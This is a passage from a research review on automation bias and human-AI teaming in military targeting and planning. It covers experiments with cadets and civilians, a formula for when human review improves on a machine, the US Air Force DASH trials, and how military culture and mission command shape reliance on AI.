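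### The nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in national security. The sample was about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. It was representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where it covered only city-dwellers. The survey data are from 2022, so most participants had probably never used a chatbot like today's.

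Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the shape of its wings and tail. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only some or none of the aircraft's identifying features. After they answered, a "team member" usually offered a recommendation, and they could keep their answer or switch. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

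Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. People who know nothing about AI might distrust it, those who know a little might think they understand it without knowing where it fails, and those who know a lot should be able to tell when to question it. The results fitted this curve. Among participants who received AI advice, the estimated chance of switching their answer was 20% for those with the least AI background, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the most. The background score combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. For familiarity alone, the figures were 19%, 29% and 22%.

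People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This fits the idea that people rely on a machine more when their own skill is weak.

The curve tracks how often people switched, whether the advice was good or bad, so a fall from 25% to 16% might mean better judgement or just more stubbornness. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence for better judgement. Among people who did badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's advice, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%. The upper end of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

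If the curve is right, a short course that makes officers familiar with AI but teaches them little about its failures could lead them to rely on it more. The experiment cannot confirm this because it compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

### Cadets and machine advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

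The main comparison used the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. These rates are low partly because the AI was right in many of the trials. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

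Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the instructions described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Civilians switched about equally often in both conditions, at 11.7% and 11.4%. So the cadets were better calibrated in this respect, since they gave more weight to the adviser that was apparently more reliable.

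Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years later than the civilians, after chatbots had become common, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. The task also measured only errors of commission, so it cannot show whether cadets would miss something the machine failed to flag.

The study's other main result is that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would make distrust much more common than automation bias, but that figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But its 1,592 civilian trials almost exactly match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% ≈ 1,580), and the cadets' 516 trials match in the same way. The count therefore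 seems to include people who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them.

Wrong advice had a much larger effect when people could not check it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone strikes, with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw a series of eight pictures, each shown for 650 milliseconds and marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, and its opinion was random.

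When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy when it disagreed fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and in hindsight it was, because the advice was worthless. But the participants got no feedback to show this, and someone who only half remembers a symbol and believes the robot saw it clearly has a decent reason to defer to it. The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real target identification.

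Still, the contrast with the aircraft task is useful. An officer who can open the video and has time to watch it is in roughly the cadets' position, while an officer who has only a label and a score is closer to Holbrook's participants.

Machine advice can also sway people on moral questions that have no agreed answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command simulation. They then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, which ranged from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers to the reverse. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer: 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28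 of those 30 changed again.

So the robot had about as much influence as a person, and neither had a lasting effect on most cadets. But every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers simply because someone asked the question again.

### Fluent language, scores, time and fatigue

Language models give advice in confident, well-formed prose. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that this fluency may worsen automation bias. People often judge a colleague's competence partly by how clearly the colleague explains things, but a language model can explain a wrong answer as clearly as a right one, so officers have fewer signs that an answer needs checking.

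Direct evidence is more limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but notes that none of the studies it found had tested it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a 900-person experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political topics. But GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, so its success may have come from tailoring its arguments. In Holbrook and colleagues' online experiment, participants deferred to talking robots in about 68% of disagreements, compared with 65% for a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. The difference is small, but the robots only made brief remarks and did not argue their case.

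*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias, a tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, after a leading language model gave them incorrect diagnostic advice.

A confidence score could help with calibration if it were accurate. If 87% of the buildings with a score of 87% really were depots, the officer could spend more time on the buildings with lower scores. But the score could also encourage complacency about high-scoring buildings and give the officer a precise number to anchor on. The aircraft experiments varied only the description of the adviser's training and did not test numerical scores. In the nine-country sample, the description made a real difference only to people who already had above-average trust in AI.

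People also feel more confident when a machine agrees with them. In Holbrook's study, participants' confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale when a robot agreed with them, even though its answers were random. An officer who sees a depot may feel more certain when software also labels it a depot, even if the label adds no information.

Time pressure makes errors harder to catch. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. With 12 seconds to decide, they caught fewer bad recommendations than with 25. In another experiment, by Rieger and Manzey, people searched luggage X-rays for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, and time pressure affected their performance both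 with and without a decision aid. Some of what looks like automation bias in a busy headquarters may therefore be an effect of hurrying.

Salatino and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators deciding whether to attack. They had either 4 or 15 seconds per decision, with or without AI advice. The researchers expected participants to rely more on the AI under time pressure, but the only effect they report on the attack rate is that of the type of scenario. Participants attacked 96% of the time when the attack was clearly justified, 2% when it was clearly wrong and 60% when it was morally difficult. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of time or advice.

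Decision aids may be most useful when people are tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* studied how people detected undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve performance at times of day when people were alert, but people using it did not perform worse as they tired. Their use of the software also stayed reasonably well calibrated, but tired participants grew more confident in their false alarms. If the same happened in targeting, an exhausted officer might find as many real targets as before but be harder to talk out of mistaken ones.

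### Feeling less in control

Working with a machine also changes people's *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing an event through one's own action. Psychologists can ask people about this feeling directly or measure it indirectly through their perception of time. The same interval between a movement and its effect seems shorter to people when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary.

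Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a flight simulator. When another aircraft appeared in their path, participants had to change course, with four levels of help:

1. The participant chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to engage it.
2. The computer chose the heading, and the participant entered and engaged it.
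3. The computer chose and entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
4. The computer did everything, and the participant watched.

After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the delay between the engagement of the command and the message reporting the result. At the end of each block, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step up in automation, the delay seemed longer and the ratings fell.

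The drop in participants' sense of control between the first and third arrangements matters most for targeting. In both, nothing happened until the participant pressed the button, so a human was fully in the loop, but participants felt less in control when the computer had made the choice. An officer who approves a ready-made target is in much the same position. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), who include several US Army researchers, report a common premise in debates about autonomous weapons that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not acceptable human control.

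Berberian's experiment had only 13 participants, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. But later work with soldiers found a similar result on the direct measure. Salatino and colleagues asked cadets and officers to rate their responsibility for each decision from −100 to 100. The average was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. Ratings were also slightly lower when participants had 4 seconds to decide than when they had 15.

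The indirect measure does not always match what people report. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), members of the same research group gave cadets in a similar drone task either an aggressive or a cautious AI adviser. The advice influenced what the cadets did in morally difficult cases, and they said they felt less responsible with either adviser. Yet the indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the difficult cases. People may feel that an action is their own and still see the decision as partly someone else's.

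It is unclear whether these feelings lead to worse decisions. A drop of six points on a 200-point scale is small, and Salatino and colleagues report no matching change in how often participants attacked. Tsamados and colleagues raised the concern that operators who feel less in control also monitor less well, but that concern is more about the long run, and these experiments were too short to test it.

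### Whether explanations help

The most common proposal for calibrating trust is to have the machine explain its output. Seeing why the software chose "depot" should let the officer accept the good labels and reject the bad ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into two main groups: those that help people understand the system and its reliability, through explanations or statements of certainty, and those that push people to consider the evidence themselves.

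Explanations often fail to help people tell good advice from bad. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, with advice from an AI model. Two of the three set-ups included written analysis from a language model. The set-ups did not differ significantly in accuracy, overreliance (the share of the AI's wrong answers that people followed) or underreliance (the share of its right answers that they did not follow).

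Visual explanations have a similar problem. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays with the help of the AI's verdict and a heatmap highlighting the parts of the image that most influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. The feedback helped overall, but the heatmap did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. It shows where the system found its evidence. Viewers still have to judge whether that evidence is good, which students find hard.

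An explanation seems most likely to help when it makes the answer easier to check. Suppose the software labels a site a depot because lorries unload there at night, and links to the clips. An officer with time to open one will see that the lorries are unloading sacks of flour. If the software reports only that heat traces and traffic patterns match those of known depots, the officer learns something about the software but cannot test the claim, and may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Research that Kahn and colleagues summarise fits this account. The designs that best reduce automation bias get people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

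The other group of remedies includes *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can use the advice. The system might withhold its recommendation until the person has spent some time on the problem, or show it only on request. Buçinca and colleagues found that these measures reduced overreliance in a meal-planning task, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying them for decisions about lethal force.

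Holbrook's own results give some reason to doubt that making an officer answer before seeing the software's answer will help. Participants had already committed to an answer when they heard from the robot, and most still gave it up when the robot disagreed. The symbol was gone by then, so they could check their answer only against their memory. Answering first will probably work better if the officer can go back to the video when the software disagrees.

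Warnings are easier to provide. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI system's biases. In one experiment, some participants were told how often the system was wrong and others how often it was right. A general warning may not be enough, though, since Holbrook's robot told everyone it could make mistakes. A warning is more useful if it specifies when the mistakes happen. If officers are told that the software often confuses bakeries with depots at night, for example, they know which labels to check.

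## Whether human-machine teams decide better than people or machines alone

A team is less accurate the more often its human members accept bad advice or reject good advice. It shows *complementarity* if it does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. Many studies test only the weaker claim that people do better with the machine than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this human augmentation and think it is worth measuring where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

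A human-machine team can be more accurate than people alone but less accurate than the machine alone. If officers are right 80% of the time alone and 86% of the time with software, the software has helped them. But if the software alone would be right 90% of the time, the team is still less accurate than the software.

### When review improves on the machine

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 buildings as ammunition depots and is right about 900 of them. An officer approves or rejects each one. The team's accuracy then depends on:

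- *a*, the probability that the machine is right (here 0.90)
- *d*, the probability that the officer corrects a wrong output
- *f*, the probability that the officer overturns a right one

The team gets a building right if the machine is right and the officer leaves its answer alone, or if the machine is wrong and the officer corrects it:

*team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d*

Say the officer wrongly rejects 5% of the real depots, which is 45 buildings. If the officer also catches half of the machine's 100 mistakes, the team gains 50 correct decisions and loses 45, so its accuracy is 0.905. If the officer catches only a tenth of the mistakes, the team gains 10 and loses 45, and its accuracy is 0.865, lower than if the officer had approved everything.

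Review therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*d* > *af*, that is, if *d/f* > *a*/(1 − *a*). That threshold is 9 for a machine that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. The second machine makes ten mistakes in 1,000, so an officer who catches all ten but wrongly rejects eleven real depots makes the team less accurate than the machine alone.

This arithmetic gives both kinds of error equal weight, which a targeting staff should not do. Rejecting a real depot loses a target, perhaps only for a day, while approving a strike on a bakery kills the people in it. The officer who catches only a tenth of the mistakes still prevents 10 wrongful strikes, but also rejects 45 real depots. That is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than 4.5 times as bad as a missed depot, and most people would probably say it is.

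*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) provides real values for the formula, using data from seven medical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was simulated in five of the studies.

| | Knee scans | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
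| Machine alone (*a*) | 80% | 73% |
| Wrong outputs corrected (*d*) | 66% | 42% |
| Right outputs overturned (*f*) | 20% | 5.5% |
| *d/f* needed to beat the machine | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| *d/f* achieved | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Team | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists who read the knee scans caught more of the machine's mistakes than the endoscopists, but they overturned a fifth of its right answers, so their team did worse than the machine alone. The endoscopists mostly accepted the machine's right answers, and their team did better than either the endoscopists or the machine alone.

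Teams showed complementarity in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, and Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine makes people less willing or able to correct it. Their counts suggest that rejecting good advice was the bigger problem. In all four studies, clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis against correct advice far more often than they gave up a right diagnosis for wrong advice (238 times against 21 with the knee scans). The clinicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. If so, making officers answer first could reduce overreliance but also lead them to reject more good advice.

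### When person and machine share a source

An officer can correct the software only if they know or notice something it got wrong. Suppose 80 of its 100 mistakes come from an outdated register that still lists some bakeries as army stores. The officer checks the proposals against the same register, so all 80 wrong labels look correct. An officer who would normally catch half of the mistakes now catches 10 of the other 20 and none of the 80. This lowers *d* from 0.5 to 0.1 and the team's accuracy from 0.905 to 0.865. If all the mistakes came from the register, *d* would be close to zero, but the officer might still reject some real depots for other reasons.

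A shared source also makes agreement misleading. Suppose two independent sources are each right 80% of the time, and they agree on one of two equally likely answers. The probability that they are right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If one source merely repeats the other, the probability is still 80%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who mistakes this repetition for independent agreement. The overlap then does harm in two ways, because the machine's advice adds less information and the person counts the shared part twice.

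People and machines can also make the same mistakes without sharing a database. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on clinicians who work with language models, cites evidence from breast screening that the lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. It proposes that hospitals check how often clinician and model fail on the same case. A military staff would need the same check, because it could not tell from separate accuracy figures for the officer and the software how many of the software's mistakes the officer would catch.

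### What the experiments found

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the 370 resulting comparisons as *Hedges' g*, roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

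When participants chose from a fixed set of options, human-machine teams did worse than the better of the human or machine alone, by 0.27, but they did better by 0.19 when the task was to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, since only 34 comparisons involved creation, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving or rejecting a target is a choice between fixed options, while drafting a plan is closer to creation.

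Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. The combination gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. One of the reviewed studies shows this with an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%, less than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%, more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. The pattern is awkward for armed forces, because they have most reason to buy software for work that it does better than their staff.

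Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. This produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As in that review, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35.

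The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. Those experiments can show that people improved with AI, but not whether the AI would have done better without them. The loss shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models it covers are probably well behind today's. Better models would raise *a*, which would raise the threshold a human reviewer has to meet.

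Some of the losses may come from the design of the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers in the first review and found that most studies did not let participants learn from the outcomes of their decisions. It found tentative evidence of better results in the studies that did. AI explanations were associated with complementarity when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they did not, which is the situation of an officer who never finds out what was in the building.

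### Other ways to divide the work

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams with some division of labour compared more favourably with people alone, and with the better of the person or AI working alone, than other teams did. They treat this as a lead for future experiments because other features of those studies could explain the difference.

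One way to divide the work is to accept the machine's confident answers and give people only the uncertain ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model got only 46 of them right. At that accuracy, even a fairly poor reviewer could improve on the model, because the share of its wrong answers they correct needs to exceed only about 0.6 times the share of its right answers they spoil. But when people saw the model's two leading answers, they did much better on the questions it had got right and no better on those it had got wrong.

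*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar problem in fact-checking, where people relied too much on the model when they saw its verdict together with its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. Showing them the evidence without the verdict might work better. Even then, nobody would review the machine's confident mistakes. Software that relies on an outdated register, for example, may misidentify a bakery with high confidence.

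Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, propose more general conditions for complementarity. They expect teams to gain most on complex, uncertain tasks where people and machines make different mistakes that can offset each other. They think AI alone often does best on well-defined tasks, while people keep an advantage in open-ended strategic work that depends on unwritten context.

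They also propose five principles for designing a team. The targeting staff would:

1. State its goals and limits, including which sites it must not strike.
2. Give each job to whoever does it better, for instance by having the software scan the district and the officer judge the doubtful buildings.
3. Decide in advance when the officer must question an output, and what happens if they disagree.
4. Record where each piece of information came from, so that the officer can see when two apparent confirmations come from the same register.
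5. Train and test the officer and the software together, and review their mistakes afterwards.

These proposals are sensible, but the paper is a synthesis of other research and does not test them together. Its "sweet spot" for teaming includes classification and diagnosis, which are mostly choices between fixed options. Vaccaro's 2024 review found average losses in tasks of that kind, so the requirement that people and machines make different mistakes seems to matter more than the type of task. The second principle also has the problem that what machines do better keeps changing. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratories, small deployments and early prototypes, and may not carry over to high-stakes work.

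### The US Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tried AI tools with military operators in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For DASH 3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built software to draft courses of action. For a bomber strike, the software might propose several routes, each with its own refuelling, cyber support and measures against air defences.

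The official account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people wrote. It also reports that the software took less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes.

Neither percentage measures a team, despite the name of the series. The release doesn't report a team score, which would be the share of plans that were viable after an operator had reviewed and edited the software's drafts. The closest it comes is a remark by one participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. At 97%, *a/(1 − a)* is about 32, so editing would raise the score only if operators repaired bad plans at more than 32 times the rate at which they spoiled good ones. That looks difficult for people who got only about half of their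 own plans right, although checking a plan may be easier than writing one.

The Air Force also graded its own experiment, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither account names the judges or explains whether they knew which plans came from machines. The headline result compares the performance of the best of several tools with people's overall performance, not with that of the best human crew.

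Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave Breaking Defense several other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately put operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand, and people often forgot or misremembered the details. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance so that its software could use them, and the one-minute figure presumably leaves out this human work. Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and none of the tools was ready for operations.

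DASH 3 is decent evidence that software can quickly turn well-prepared, unfamiliar material into plausible plans. It is much weaker evidence about how well experienced planners would do in their own field, and it doesn't show whether they would improve the software's plans.

The other experiments in the series do not settle this either. DASH 2, held earlier in 2025, tested software that matches weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes a final comparison between people alone and people with the software, but its performance figures are for the software, which made recommendations in under ten seconds with accuracy "on par" with people's.

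Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while operators produced three in 16 minutes, but some of the software's options were not viable. He gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for cloudy weather. An operator who looks at the forecast could catch that, so a person might well improve the decision in this case.

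A larger exercise in May 2026 combined several tools. One captain said his team used them to complete five or six tasks in the time that one had taken before, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). This describes people working with machines, but it measures how much they did, not how well. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes trial runs with and without the companies' tools but also gives no accuracy figures. The Air Force could find out whether teams decide better by having the same judges score plans from people, from the software and from both together, without knowing which was which.

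### From the laboratory to war

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teams published between 2015 and 2025. Aviation, defence, emergency response and healthcare each made up a substantial share, but so did gaming. The review did not grade the studies' quality, and it calls for more research that follows teams over time in real settings. An earlier healthcare review it cites found that AI often helped clinicians, but that teams rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the machine alone.

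Teams could perform better in a headquarters than in the laboratory. Many laboratory participants have little practice at the task and no access to other information, whereas an officer may know the district and can ask for another source. In the 2026 update, crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online jobs, gained less from AI than other participants.

But there are stronger reasons to expect war to be harder. Experimenters usually set the machine to make mistakes fairly often, as in the mammogram experiment. Deployed software may be wrong much less often. That would raise the threshold and tend to lower *d*, since people miss a larger share of a machine's mistakes when it is reliable.

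Experimenters also know the right answers, whereas a headquarters may never learn what was in many of the buildings. If it doesn't, it cannot calculate *a*, *d* or *f*. The enemy is also trying to mislead the headquarters. A convincing decoy would fool both the software that analyses a video and the officer who watches it, so the officer's review would not correct the software's error.

The exact effect sizes therefore should not be applied to war. The general pattern is that people do better with AI than without it, but the team does worse than the better of the two would alone. This has held for both older and generative AI, and a military staff should probably expect the same until its own tests show otherwise.

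### What to compare a team with

Most of the experiments compare a human-machine team with a person working alone, but military staff rarely work alone. For a commander deciding whether to buy the software, the fair comparison is with the existing all-human staff, given the same data and deadline. Kargarnovin and colleagues cite research in which teams that included AI had lower trust and weaker shared understanding than all-human teams. That counts against the software, but it does not show that the mixed teams made worse decisions, because the software's information could help more than the weaker coordination hurts.

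An all-human staff is a poor baseline for other decisions. To find out whether an officer's review improves the accuracy of software already in use, a commander has to compare the officer and software together with the software alone. This comparison is useful even if law or policy requires the officer to stay, because it would show whether the review needs more time or better sources.

A human-machine team can also make fewer mistakes per decision but more in total, because it makes more decisions. Suppose an all-human staff assesses 1,000 possible targets and gets 10% wrong, while a human-machine team assesses 5,000 in the same time and gets 5% wrong. The team's error rate is half the staff's, but the team makes 250 mistakes to the staff's 100.

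## How military culture and organisation shape the team

In the earlier formula, the rates at which people correct wrong outputs (*d*) and overturn right ones (*f*) depend partly on the unit they work in. Two brigades could receive the same targeting software and make different mistakes with it. In the first, the colonel reads out the number of targets cleared at each morning's briefing, and an officer who rejects an entry has to explain why. In the second, standing orders require the officer to open the video before deciding, and any analyst in the room can hold back an entry. The first brigade will probably approve more of the software's errors, while the second will probably reject or delay more real targets.

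*From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021) uses "military culture" to mean the beliefs and values that officers share and the ways of operating they accept. Armies write part of it down as doctrine, their official account of how to fight, and pass it on through training and barrack life. Culture can limit how an army uses technology. In 1940, French tanks were in many respects better than German ones, but French officers dismissed armoured manoeuvre and relied on defence because they doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out an offensive. Culture can also favour a new technology. Between the wars, the Irish Army embraced the British model of mechanisation, which Ireland could hardly afford, because it suited the officers' idea of a professional army.

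### What Australian officers expected

Neads and colleagues interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert. They picked officers from both headquarters and field units and asked about the period up to 2030. The Army's own research centre funded the work.

The officers saw the appeal of human-machine teams for a small army. In one Army concept, an infantry company of about 100 soldiers with robots would have the combat power of a battlegroup today, a much larger force. But many of those soldiers would direct and oversee machines, and the Army has built its identity around fighting at close quarters. One officer described a light infantry army that sees technology as "something you've got to carry on your back". Neads and colleagues think officers may accept the change if the machines clearly help in battle, because they also take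 pride in getting results.

Trust between soldiers depends partly on integrity, loyalty and a sense of mutual obligation. A machine cannot return loyalty, so officers judge it on whether it is reliable, predictable and useful. They also forgive its failures less readily than a colleague's. On one British Army exercise, a new battle management system, which displays units on a shared digital map, showed out-of-date positions because the radio links were too slow. The staff began checking every position by voice and eventually went back to paper maps. Australian officers described switching off or ignoring similar systems.

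Rank can hide this kind of rejection. During a large exercise in 2017, an Australian brigade commander was personally committed to the new system. Without his realising, his staff kept working in the traditional way and used the system to make what amounted to a slide show for him. In a survey of commanders, he would presumably have reported that the system was a success in his brigade.

Some officers feared that "weak-minded officers" would trust the machine too much and leave decisions to it, or that an officer who overrode it would later struggle to justify that choice in court. The second fear can produce the same behaviour as automation bias, even in an officer who does not trust the software too much. An officer may doubt the label "ammunition depot" and still approve it, because approval is easier to defend.

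The study also considers second-order effects, meaning the consequences of the consequences:

- **Headquarters.** Earlier digital systems produced so much information that headquarters grew to handle it, which made them slow to move and easy to find. Automation could let more of the staff work from a safe distance. On one recurring exercise, the forward part of a brigade headquarters had already shrunk from about 250 people to 75 in this way. But the arrangement relies on radio links that an enemy can detect or jam.
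- **Soldiers.** If machines replace most people at the front, each remaining soldier matters more, both tactically and politically. This could expose them to new risks.
- **Opponents.** A force built to find an enemy's electronic emissions may do worse against fighters who emit very little.
- **Skills.** Some officers thought that digital systems were already causing basic military skills to fade.

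The interviews record what a small group in one army expected of technology that mostly did not exist yet, and they predate the spread of large language models. They cannot show how common these views are, or how officers would behave with a machine that worked well. The accounts of abandoned map systems are stronger evidence because they describe what people actually did.

### Command by intent

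In mission command, superiors state their intent and subordinates choose how to fulfil it. Suppose a colonel tells a captain to stop supplies reaching the enemy's forward troops for two days. The captain plans to destroy a bridge, finds it crowded with refugees, and blocks the road beyond it instead. The captain can change the plan without asking because the colonel gave the purpose of the order.

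Software told only to "close the bridge" might still rank the bridge as the best target. A current language model could read the full order and might well suggest the road, but the colonel would need to know beforehand that it could be relied on to make such adjustments sensibly. Officers build that confidence in each other by planning and rehearsing together. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) argues that teams with AI members form a shared picture of the task in a fundamentally different way, because people and AI process and communicate information differently.

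*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) is more hopeful about extending mission command to military robots. It presents a language called JSwarm as a first step towards translating the phrases of doctrine into the representations a computer needs. Such a translation could convey a colonel's stated orders, but it is less clear how it would convey the things a colonel leaves out because any captain would know them.

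AI could also change how officers command each other. The Prussian army developed the forerunner of mission command in the nineteenth century, when armies had become too large and fast for commanders to direct with the communications they had. Today a general can watch a platoon on live video and intervene. One of the Australian officers said that mission command and micromanagement "tend to go hand-in-hand", although others thought the doctrine was still strong. Some pointed out that it had always allowed commanders to supervise closely those subordinates they did not yet trust.

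Neads and colleagues think AI could lead commanders either to delegate more or to intervene more. Better software might make subordinates more capable and their superiors more willing to delegate, and the danger of being detected might discourage constant radio calls. But commanders might also use the extra information to intervene, and the officers' experience of earlier digital systems suggests that this is more likely. The captain at the bridge may then wait for permission, knowing that the colonel is looking at the same screen.

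### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and Navy have used similar automated air-defence systems for decades. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help identify them, and guide interceptors towards them. Both can wait for a person to authorise a launch, or fire by themselves unless a person stops them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the two services organised people around these machines.

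*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account of the Army's side. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates lower, among friendly and civilian aircraft. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode.

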